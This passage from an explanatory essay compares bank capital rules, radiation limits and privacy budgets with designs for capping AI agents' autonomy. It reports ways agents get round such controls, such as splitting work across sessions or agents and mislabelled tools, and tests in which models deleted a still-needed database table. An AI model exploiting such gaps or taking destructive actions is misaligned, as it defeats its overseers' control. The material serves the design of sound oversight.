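| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
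| Consumer loans | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| **Total** | **400** | | **170** |

The bank needs 8% of $170 million, or $13.6 million. The rule caps the weighted total at 12.5 times the bank's capital.

The case for adding is weaker for bank capital than for radiation. In 2003 the economist Michael Gordy showed that the capital charge for a loan can be the same whatever else the bank holds only if the bank has a very large number of small loans and only one common factor, such as the state of the economy, can push borrowers into default together. Real banks make some very large loans and lend heavily in particular regions and industries. The rules also ignored links between, for example, mortgages and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on other assets).

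Another flaw of broad weights was that a loan to a solid company counted the same as a loan to a shaky one. The second version of the rules, published in 2004, therefore let large banks use their own estimates in the regulator's formula if supervisors approved their models. The most important estimate was the *probability of default*, the chance that the borrower fails to pay within a year. A lower estimate gave the loan a lower weight, so the bank needed less capital.

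### What happened when banks supplied the estimates

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010 and compared each bank before and after supervisors approved its risk models. After approval, the ratio of risk-weighted assets to total assets fell by 0.029 from an average of 0.515. With the same capital, the average bank's capital ratio rose from 10.57% to 11.21%, a large increase given that regulators were arguing over changes of about two percentage points.

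Regulators had partly intended such a fall, and banks might have moved into safer loans, measured risk better or made honest mistakes. Mariathasan and Merrouche couldn't observe motives, so they looked for patterns that only manipulation would explain. The fall was concentrated in banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. It was smaller in countries with strong outside auditing and larger where a supervisor had many such banks to watch. Among banks that later failed, reported risk rose beforehand at those using the standard weights but fell at those that used their own models and were short of capital.

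When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the kinds of loan each bank made, the average effect was no longer statistically significant, though few banks published enough detail for this test. The effect at weakly capitalised banks remained significant.

A German study comes closer to isolating the cause. Supervisors there approved models one portfolio at a time, so two banks could lend to the same company and both estimate its chance of defaulting within a year, while only one used its estimate to set capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that for the same company in the same year, the estimates that counted towards capital were 22% to 29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet losses on the loans with the lower estimates were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates, which suggests that the banks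 knew about the risk. With actual default rates in place of the estimates, the required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studied loans that several US banks had made jointly, for which each bank had to report its own estimate of the risk. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loan. The gap in the probability of default was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The pattern also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself as its capital changed, a test that allows for some banks being more optimistic than others.

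### Goodhart's law and the work that nobody measures

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. Behn and colleagues see the German results as a case of this principle, known as *Goodhart's law*, and one of their findings shows how it can work without anyone falsifying a figure. When a bank moved existing loans to the new system, its estimates for those borrowers didn't change significantly. But loans made in the year after the reform defaulted more often than predicted, and by 2010 the underestimate was about one percentage point larger for them than for loans made the year before.

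One possible explanation is that banks sought out companies that a model rated as safer than an experienced loan officer would. Before the reform, a bank gained nothing from that difference. Afterwards, such a company was an ideal customer, because it paid the interest rate of a risky borrower but required only as much capital as a safe one. Banks that pursued these customers would end up with many loans whose risk the model had underestimated.

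In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a related problem, in which an employee divides time between two tasks and the employer can measure only one. The employee will keep doing both only if an extra hour on each brings the same reward. If the employer pays only for the measured task, all the effort goes to it. A school that pays teachers by test results may get less of whatever the tests don't measure. The employer may do better with a flat wage, even though one task is easy to measure.

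Bank staff have a similar *multitask problem*. They can gather information that is hard to write down, such as doubts about a borrower's management, or look for defensible ways to report a lower estimate, but only the lower estimate saves capital. In the American data, the link between low capital and low estimates was concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know least. Weakly capitalised banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on the loans less well, which suggests that less information had gone into them.

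The same could happen under a cap on autonomy. If a written log-review procedure lowers an agent's score and careful reading of the log does not, a team with little allowance left will write procedures. A tighter cap strengthens that incentive. This is a reason to use a poor measure as a guide instead of enforcing it strictly.

### The leverage ratio and the output floor

Close supervision of the models helped but wasn't enough. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) reports that a European Central Bank review from 2016 to 2021 produced more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about 12% on the models it covered, but large unexplained differences between banks remained. Regulators added two cruder limits.

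The *leverage ratio* requires capital of at least 3% of total exposure, whatever the assets' risk weights. For the small bank with $400 million, that is $12 million, less than the $13.6 million that the weighted rule requires. If the bank's own models halved its risk weights, the weighted rule would require only $6.8 million, but the leverage ratio would still require $12 million.

An earlier working paper by Mariathasan and Merrouche, *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, shows why a regulator might want both rules. Among banks under the 2004 rules, the weighted ratio predicted failures better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the unweighted ratio predicted them better when that risk was high.

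A bank that is up against the leverage ratio needs the same capital for a government bond as for a consumer loan, so it has a reason to swap the bond for the riskier loan. In November 2025, American regulators eased the standards for the largest banks to reduce disincentives to low-risk activities such as trading government debt, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue final rule to modify certain regulatory capital standards* (2025). They kept the 3% minimum and changed the buffer on top of it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Federal Banking Agencies Finalize the eSLR Rule, With Some Adjustments*, 2025).

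Colliard (2015) objects more fundamentally, arguing that unweighted ratios are counterproductive because the problem is what banks hide about their models. He would penalise banks that report low risk weights and then suffer abnormal losses. Supervisors already do this for trading models, but he concedes that the penalty needs changing when the uncertainty is about rare, extreme losses.

The *output floor* keeps the models but limits the benefit from them:

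Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (72.5% × the figure under standard weights)

Arnal and Lannoo repeat the Basel Committee's example of a bank whose risk-weighted assets are 76 by its own models and 140 by the standard approach. The floor is 72.5% of the standard figure, or 101.5, so at 8% the bank needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. That is still less than the 11.2 it would need with standard weights alone, but lowering its own estimate further would not reduce the requirement.

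The floor is only partly in force. In the European Union it stands at 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Britain starts its phase-in in January 2027 and, according to KPMG, also finishes in 2030. Eurofi (2026) reports that British banks may keep their existing models for market risk until 2028, so that Britain can choose to align with the American rules. The American proposal of March 2026 has no general floor, because it abolishes most of the internal models that a floor would limit. It keeps models for trading risk, but in some cases a bank could use the standard figure if that is lower, so the standard figure would act as a ceiling instead of a floor. *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year* (Schroeder, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve expected to adopt its rules in December.

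European banks want the capital floor relaxed, and their complaint is reasonable, since the floor makes a bank with safe mortgages hold more capital than its risk warrants. Arnal and Lannoo worry more about how the floor would be relaxed. They expect a series of separate requests, such as extensions and waivers, that are each defensible but would together erode it. AI agents accumulate permissions in much the same way, through requests that each seem reasonable.

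### Privacy: a sum with a proof

In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined *differential privacy*, a guarantee for published statistics that works by adding randomness. A procedure has a privacy loss of at most ε (epsilon) if changing one person's data never makes any possible result more than e^ε times as likely.

A coin is enough to build such a procedure. Suppose a phone asks its owner whether they used a certain emoji today. The owner secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People who used the emoji answer yes 75% of the time, and people who didn't answer yes 25% of the time. Either answer is at most three times as likely from one group as from the other, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The company collecting the answers can still estimate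 how many people used the emoji, because it knows how much noise the coin tosses add.

Suppose the phone then asks an unrelated question in the same way, such as whether the owner looked up a medical term. The coin flips are independent, so the probabilities multiply. A given pair of answers can be up to nine times as likely from one person as from another, and the natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, the sum of the two losses. Losses add in this way under the *composition theorem* for any questions, including ones that the company picks after seeing earlier answers, and whatever an attacker already knows.

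The sum is an upper bound, and it overestimates the total when there are many small losses. A hundred questions with a loss of 0.1 each add up to 10, but a theorem from 2010 gives a tighter bound of about 6.3, if one accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the guarantee fails. The plain sum is still safe to use because it never underestimates the total loss.

Epsilon doesn't measure harm, though. The question about emojis and the one about medical terms each add 1.1 to the total, although most people would mind much more if the second answer leaked. The theorem also can't determine how large a total is acceptable. The US Census Bureau set a fixed total for all the redistricting data it published from its 2020 census. An April 2021 trial version had a total of 12.2, and the bureau settled on 19.61 after feedback from people who needed more accurate figures. Users could see the inaccuracy in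 their own tables but not the loss of privacy, so nearly all the pressure was for a higher total.

### Apple's daily allowance

Apple began to collect statistics with differential privacy in 2016 but didn't say how large the privacy loss, ε, was. Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the Mac software to find out, and published *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* in 2017. Each item a Mac submitted had a loss of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data, and the allowance reset every day.

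At ε = 16, e^ε is nearly 9 million, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The permitted total was 112 after a week and 5,840 after a year. A user who submitted little lost much less, but a budget is meant to limit the most that can be lost. The theorem and the arithmetic within each day were correct, but the designers had set a daily limit without capping the total.

Apple disputed the findings, objecting among other things to adding the losses from different kinds of data, which it said it didn't link to one another. If nobody can link two submissions to the same person, the sum overstates the danger. But that defence requires trusting Apple's handling of the data, and differential privacy was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

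Apple has since published its settings, so outsiders no longer have to dismantle the software to learn them. For example, ε is 4 for emojis and 2 for the types of health data that people edit, each with one submission a day. Apple also states that submissions carry no identifier and that it deletes them within three months. But the limits on ε are still daily, and Apple gives no lifetime total.

### Applying this to grants of autonomy

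Nobody has a rule for combining the office assistant's grants that is as good as the rule for radiation or privacy. The experiments on tools and memory contradict simple adding, so a company can't assume it as the ICRP does. The composition theorem doesn't apply either, because it covers only answers with noise added, and an email that quotes a contract has no finite ε. But the theorem gives an upper bound on total privacy loss, and the company can be similarly cautious by setting weights too high rather than too low.

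A team that rates the impact of an agent it wants has the same incentive to underrate it as a bank rating its own assets. The ICRP is a better model because it doesn't run any of the plants that its weights constrain. But its weights draw on decades of cancer records, while an independent rater of AI agents would have to start from judgement and revise the weights as incidents accumulate. In the meantime, a company could use Colliard's penalty and cut the allowance of any team whose low-rated agent causes serious damage, which doesn't require knowing the right weight in advance. Serious incidents are rare, though, so the penalty would often come late or not at all.

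The output floor is the easiest part to copy. After its four grants the assistant scored 7.2 on OWASP's formula, and credit for strong safeguards lowered that to 4.8. A floor at 72.5% of the score without credit would stop the reduction at 5.2, still below the 6.5 that the assistant scored before any of the grants. To prevent safeguards from cancelling more than the grants added, the floor would have to be about 90%. A limit that ignores ratings, such as a maximum number of outgoing emails per night, would work like the leverage ratio. It would also have the same defect, because a harmless meeting reminder would use up as much of the limit as a leaked contract.

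Whether an allowance should renew depends on what used it up. A bank gets its allowance back when a borrower repays, because the risk is gone. A worker's radiation dose accumulates, and the yearly limit is tolerable because careers end. Forty-five years at 20 mSv a year adds up to 900 mSv, and the ICRP chose the limit with a lifetime total of about 1,000 mSv in mind. Apple's daily allowance for privacy loss had no such end, so the total could keep growing.

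Standing permissions are like loans. If the company withdraws the assistant's email tool, the assistant can't send any more emails, and the team can fairly get that part of its allowance back. Emails already sent are like a radiation dose, because starting a new month doesn't undo them. Persistent memory is a bit like both. If the company turns the feature off but the assistant can still read its old notes, they can still lead it to skip a confirmation, so the team should get the allowance back only once somebody has deleted them.

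## Budgets with several limits and forbidden combinations

A company can count both the office assistant's permissions and its actions, such as sending an email, against the assistant's allowance. It can also replace the single total with several limits that must all hold. Researchers have built both kinds of design for AI agents, but the idea of using up a risk allowance one action at a time predates AI agents.

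### Risk tokens

In 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, criticised the way the government protected its secrets. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel wanted the country to decide how many secret and top-secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, and then to share information up to that level of risk. Every operation carries some risk, so the only way to avoid it entirely is to stop operating. The Washington Times (2004) reported that the panel also wanted to judge each transaction instead of each document. For example, showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than giving them a paper copy.

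Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, repeat the panel's example of a unit, in which one token was the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document on screen for one day. Other kinds of access would be valued in the same tokens so that people could trade them, but the panel didn't explain how to calculate the values.

Cheng's group, from IBM and the Department of Defense, proposed a calculation. The system multiplies the value of a document by the probability that the reader will leak it. That probability combines the chance that the reader gives in to temptation, P₁, with the chance that they let something slip, P₂:

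P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂

If the two chances are 2% and 1% and the document is worth $100,000, the risk is 0.0298 × $100,000, or $2,980. The system allows requests with risk below a lower boundary without using any credit, and refuses those above an upper one. In between, it deducts the excess over the lower boundary from the reader's personal line of risk credit. With a lower boundary of $1,000, this request would use $1,980 of credit. Managers periodically compare what each person achieved with the credit they used, and adjust the credit. In another version, the organisation issues a fixed number of risk units and staff buy and sell them, so that the units go to whoever expects the most benefit.

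Cheng and colleagues state that the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of the credit lines, but their charging rule doesn't guarantee this. A hundred requests with a risk of $900 each would add $90,000 of expected loss without using any credit.

The probabilities are also uncertain. The system ranks requests by how tempting a leak would be, and someone then converts the ranking into probabilities, which only have to rise with rank. Cheng's group admits that the conversion is a guess and replies that every access rule is a guess too. That is fair, but the charges still have the same weakness as totals of ordinal ratings.

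*Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises another objection, that malicious users may do damage before anyone acts to limit it. An employee who expects a review has a reason to spend credit carefully, but an AI agent may not, so the review would have to affect the team that runs it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no prices. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, describes it as a formal version of an observation that Simon Willison popularised. Serious harm usually requires one session to combine three properties:

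- The agent reads input from sources that nobody has vetted.
- It can reach sensitive data or take privileged actions.
- It can communicate with the outside world or change something.

An agent may have any two of these properties on its own. With all three, it needs a person's supervision.

The office assistant starts with two of them, because outsiders can write to the manager and the inbox contains private correspondence. The email grant adds the third.

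| Version of the assistant | Properties | Person approves outgoing email | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the grants | 2 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Memory, prompts and background grants | 2 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Email grant only | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Email and prompts grants, with supplier emails listed as routine | 3 | No | No |

Of the 16 combinations of the four grants, the rule forbids the four that include both the email and prompts grants. If the company takes supplier emails off the list of routine actions, all 16 pass. These results match a sensible reviewer's concern much better than the scores did, and the rule takes a minute to apply.

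The rule is still a sum, since each property counts as 1 and the cap is 2. Ten tools that read private data count once, so the rule avoids the overcounting that affects permission counts. The company could also keep both grants by removing a different property, for example by letting the assistant read only messages from colleagues. But colleagues forward messages from outsiders, so checking the sender's address wouldn't be enough.

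Someone still has to decide what counts as sensitive or unvetted. The rule also does little about mistakes that involve no attacker, which Podala Narasimha lists as a separate kind of threat. In the experiments by Ying and colleagues, agents broke rules because a summary had left those rules out. An assistant that reads only vetted messages could still send the wrong contract to a supplier. The exception for supervised agents is only as good as the supervision, which was poor in Anthropic's test with a planted command.

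### Ceilings that shrink with each delegation

In *Bounded Agents*, Xabier Muruaga replaces the single total with six ceilings. The company sets them when a session starts, and software between the agents and their tools enforces them, so nothing a model writes can raise them.

| Ceiling | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | How many times agents may pass the work on |
| Blast radius | A running total of damage scores |
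| Irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo |
| Sensitivity | The most sensitive class of data the agents may handle |
| Cross-domain composition | Combining actions from separate areas |
| Cost | Spending on computing |

Muruaga calls the design the *Agentic Principal Chain* because authority passes from a person to an agent and then to any helper agents. A helper may do only what both its role and the agent before it allow. It inherits all of that agent's forbidden combinations and may be given more. Its ceilings can't be higher than that agent's.

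The blast radius ceiling uses a score between 0 and 1 for each resource. At any moment, an agent can reach the resources that its permissions cover and whose scores fit within what remains of its ceiling. Muruaga proves that a helper can never reach a resource that was out of reach for the agent that started it. The helper's permissions are a subset of the first agent's, its ceiling is no higher, and it starts with the first agent's spending already counted against that ceiling. Any resource that fits within what remains of the helper's ceiling therefore also fits within what remains of the first agent's. The same argument applies at each further step, so the result holds for a chain of any length.

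Suppose the office assistant has a ceiling of 1.5. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared document and 0.78 for an external email. After opening one shared document, the assistant has 1.10 left and can still send an external email. If it then starts a helper, the default setting gives the helper 70% of the assistant's ceiling, or 1.05. The 0.40 already used counts against the helper's ceiling, leaving 0.65, so the helper can open another document but can't send an external email.

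The proof covers a single chain. If the assistant starts two helpers side by side, each can have 0.65 left without violating any condition of the proof. Together they could spend 1.30, more than the assistant's 1.10. Preventing this requires a ledger that all agents in the session share.

The proof also holds for any set of scores that all agents in the chain share, so it is not evidence that the scores, which someone in the company still assigns, are right. By default, 40% of a score depends on how many people or systems an action affects, 40% on how hard it is to undo and 20% on how sensitive the data are. With these weights, an external email (0.78) scores higher than a customer's personal record (0.72). If sensitivity counted for 60% and the others for 20% each, the email would score 0.64 and the record 0.86. The running total also has the usual weakness that small actions can use up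 the budget. Ten calendar entries take up 1.4 of the assistant's 1.5, which leaves too little for an email.

### Checking each action against the earlier ones

The same software records which types of action have occurred in a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. If reading confidential files and sending messages outside form such a pair, an agent that has read a confidential file can't send messages outside. For harmful outcomes that need three or more steps, the company lists forbidden sequences.

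The software provably blocks any harmful outcome that requires a listed pair, because one of the two actions must come later, and the software refuses it once the earlier one is on record. This guarantee depends on a complete list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in a benchmark test, the share of data thefts that succeeded rose from zero to 39.9%. Writing the list seems manageable, since the areas he tested needed between three and nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences. He also measures what share of the harmful outcomes identified in advance the list covers, but a list can score 100% and still miss outcomes that nobody thought of.

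The office assistant is a harder case because answering suppliers means both reading the inbox and sending messages outside, a combination that a company would forbid to prevent leaks. The design lets the person who starts a session declare that the task needs both, and the software then lifts the restriction for that session. Longer forbidden sequences stay forbidden, and the software can still require approval for high-impact actions. But the most useful restriction for this assistant would probably be off every day.

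Muruaga tested the design on 3,154 cases, some of which overlap because two groups draw on the same benchmark tasks. In one group he assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, so that the results would depend on the software, not the model's judgement. The table gives the share of harmful attempts that succeeded.

| Harm attempted | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
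| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending data out, with the model under an attacker's control | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data, same condition | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Unwanted changes, same condition | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 60.4% consists of single actions the agent was allowed to take. A rule about combinations can't stop those, so a company would need other checks on what each action contains.

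The checks also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 pairings of a user's task with an attack, the share of user tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. On the office tasks, completion fell from 96.2% to 81.5% without approvals and to 86.7% with them. An organisation might well accept this loss in return for blocking leaks, but it is larger than the phrase "least privilege" suggests. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and *Bounded Agents* includes no data from a working deployment.

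### Limits attached to the data

The assistant's conflict between reading and sending is easier to handle if the limits apply to the information instead of the agent. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each piece of data a list of the destinations it may still reach. When an agent combines two pieces, the result may go only where both could go. If a salary spreadsheet may appear only on the user's screen and a news article may go anywhere, a summary of the two may appear on the screen but not in an email. Combining data never adds destinations to the list, so no chain of tools can restore a destination that one of the sources lacked.

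Under this scheme, the office assistant could use a supplier's messages to answer that supplier but couldn't attach a contract marked as internal. A complete ban on combining reading with sending would be unnecessary.

In live tests on 82 tasks with five models, the scheme cut the success rate of attacks from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to at most 4.8%, while the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. But the scheme relies on written descriptions of what each tool reads and where it sends data. In a separate test, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but 27.3% with naive ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the quality of these descriptions is the main obstacle to using the scheme. Muruaga's list also depends on careful authorship.

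### Money, risk and attention

*Beyond Code Generation* presents an agent's permitted autonomy as the overlap of three budgets: money, risk and human attention. A plan has to fit within all three, so a cheap, safe plan can still exceed the limits if nobody has time to check it.

The attention budget is the most original of the three. Suppose the manager can properly read forty approval requests a day and the office assistant sends twenty-five. A second agent that also sends twenty-five would push the total over the limit, however harmless its work. The company would have to drop some requests, narrow one of the agents or find another reviewer. Scoring or counting each agent separately would not reveal this problem.

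The paper still weighs unlike things against each other. It recommends ruling out plans that break mandatory constraints, then choosing the one with the highest value after subtracting weighted amounts for cost, expected loss and attention. The organisation chooses the weights. The risk budget covers the impact of failures, security exposure and how easily someone can reverse the damage, but the paper gives no method for turning these into an expected loss. Nobody has tested the proposal, so it is more useful as a reminder of what a company should limit than as a way to calculate the limits.

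### Reserving money against each action

Chen explains that the system first estimates how much larger an action's loss could be than that of its safe alternative. It reserves that amount plus a margin based on the errors in earlier estimates, so that the true extra loss should exceed the reserve only with a small, chosen probability. If the company accepts a 0.25% chance for each of twenty actions, the chance that any of them exceeds its reserve is at most 5%, even if the actions influence one another. Total extra losses therefore stay within the total reserve with a probability of at least 95%.

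This is more cautious than adding expected losses. The system doesn't return the reserve when an action turns out to be harmless, so an agent may have to stop long before it causes any real loss. The guarantee also assumes that future errors resemble past ones, and Chen hasn't yet checked it against data held back from the calibration.

The *Authority Frontier* is a curve that gives, for each size of reserve, the share of an agent's proposed actions that the system lets through, with more consequential actions counting for more. In a simulation of customer service, the curve had these points:

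| Reserve | Share of authority released | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

Raising the reserve from 200 to 400 releases 23 more points of authority and adds $10 to the average loss. Raising it from 400 to 700 releases only 14 more points and adds $95. A manager could use such a table to argue for stopping at 400.

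The curve can be much less smooth. In a database test, no run carried out a destructive action with a reserve of 6,250, but 53% did at 6,500, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. The 4% increase quadrupled the loss because it was just enough to allow an agent to delete a table. The reserve that releases half of an agent's authority also varied by a factor of 22 across Chen's four settings, so a single figure for all of a company's agents would be too tight for some and too loose for others.

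The loss also depends on the model. In another test, three models worked on a database with a table that looked unused but was still needed. With a reserve of 500, the system prevented the loss in every run. With a reserve of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five runs and the third deleted it in two. The losses are simulated, so the test compares the models' behaviour under the same limit and doesn't estimate what a real company would lose.

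### Second agents, new sessions and new labels

A team that has used up its allowance can start another agent, start a new session or describe an action differently. The designs handle this in very different ways.

| Design | Second agent | New session | Relabelled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal risk credit | Brings its own credit line | Doesn't renew the credit | Changes the charge if the sensitivity label changes |
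| Rule of Two | Can hold the missing property | Can receive unvetted text through saved notes | Passes if someone calls its source vetted |
| Agentic Principal Chain | Gets new ceilings unless the first agent started it | Renews the ceilings and clears the history | Can fall outside a forbidden pair |
| Limits on data | Not tested | Can clear the record of what the model has read | Passes if the tool's description is wrong |
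| Money, risk and attention | Shares the same reviewers | No rule given | No rule given |
| Authority Frontier | Shares the reserve within one boundary | Doesn't renew the reserve until the period rolls over | Gets the same charge in the cases Chen tested, after two fixes |

Splitting work among agents can defeat the Rule of Two even if no single agent breaks it. One agent might read outsiders' mail and private files while another sends messages. If they share information, the pair has all three properties. Similarly, two harmless skills in the study by Wang and colleagues could together match a dangerous pattern. The company therefore has to apply the rule to any group of agents that share information.

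A shared budget solves this more directly. Chen's system deducts every action from one ledger for the whole underwriting boundary, such as one merchant's dealings with one customer over a rolling period. Two agents therefore can't spend the same money, and adding a third doesn't increase the budget. The market version of the risk tokens works the same way if the organisation fixes the number of units and gives new agents none. Human attention is already a shared budget, because starting another agent doesn't give the manager more hours.

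The Agentic Principal Chain's clearest weakness is that it keeps no record from one session to the next. Muruaga tried 24 variations on prohibited actions, and the software blocked all but one, which divided the work between two sessions. Muruaga acknowledges the limitation and says that fixing it would require a lasting record. Apple's daily privacy allowance has much the same flaw. The flaw is serious for the office assistant because its memory grant lets information carry over to a new session while the restrictions protecting that information do not. Without persistent memory, the information would be lost too. A record of what an agent has read should therefore last at least as long as the agent's notes.

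Jiang and colleagues faced the same choice. Their system wrongly blocked 45% of difficult but harmless jobs, and clearing the record at the end of each task reduced that to 20%. A company that wants to catch slow leaks would have to keep the record between tasks and accept more of these errors.

Misclassified actions caused several failures in the tests. In one benchmark, the classification Muruaga used labeled two data-export tools "write" instead of "send outside", and all 60 attempts that got past the checks used these tools. With the correct label, a forbidden pair already on the list would have blocked those attempts. Chen's system classifies actions by their effects, so renaming an account deletion as archiving didn't lower its reserve. But the first version of the rules treated a deletion through a general-purpose database tool as an ordinary outside commitment and reserved 230 for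 it instead of 1,000. The revised version inspects the request before setting the reserve, but covers only the kinds of request in the test.

Chen also tested a $500 refund against ten $50 coupons. Under the first version of the rule, the refund required a reserve of 675 and the coupons required nothing. The revised rule charges 1.5 times whatever a customer has received above $50 in the period, so the coupons also come to 1.5 × $450, or 675. If the system charged for the coupons one at a time, however, a reserve of 500 would still let it approve seven of them, worth $350, before the reserve ran out. It therefore has to recognise the ten as one payment and price them together before releasing any. That works for coupons to one customer but would be much harder for a leak spread over a month of emails.

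Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, identify a more general limit on guarantees that permissions can only shrink. Tightening the conditions on a fixed list of actions never allows more than before. But the guarantee fails if the revision adds a tool or splits one action into several, as new grants often do. Muruaga's proof limits how authority spreads after a session starts, but not how much the company grants before the next one.

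### The case for one number

Defenders of a single total can reasonably complain that these designs are hard to govern. Forty agents with six ceilings each produce 240 limits, more than a board or a regulator can follow. With a single total, a director who learns that the company's agents have used 70% of a loss reserve can ask why and compare this year with last. A total also makes people argue about trade-offs in the open, because one team can get a larger share only if another takes less or the company raises the cap. The Washington Times quoted a related complaint about the old secrecy rules, that they gave no way to adjust the balance between security and operational needs.

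Separate limits involve trade-offs too, but nobody has to state them. A company that allows two irreversible actions per session and a dollar of computing has made some judgement about how much each matters. It also can't move unused allowance from one limit to another where it might be more useful.

A single figure such as "70%" also hides the trade-offs from a director, because the weights are already built into it. Chen's table is more informative because it gives both the authority and the loss at each size of reserve, but a company would need one for every kind of work. And no total with fixed weights can reliably allow every harmless combination while blocking the dangerous ones. Regulators in other fields use more than one limit. Radiation rules set separate limits for the skin and the eyes, and banks have to meet a leverage ratio as well as a risk-weighted one.

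A board that insists on one figure could use the highest percentage an agent has reached on any of its limits. If the office assistant has used 20% of its computing budget, 50% of its allowed irreversible actions and 90% of its allotment of the manager's attention, the figure is 90%. Nobody has to decide how many emails equal an hour of computing, and the team can't offset heavy use of the manager's attention by using less computing. The figure can't include forbidden combinations, because an agent either has one or doesn't. The board would need a separate list of any that the company has allowed as exceptions.
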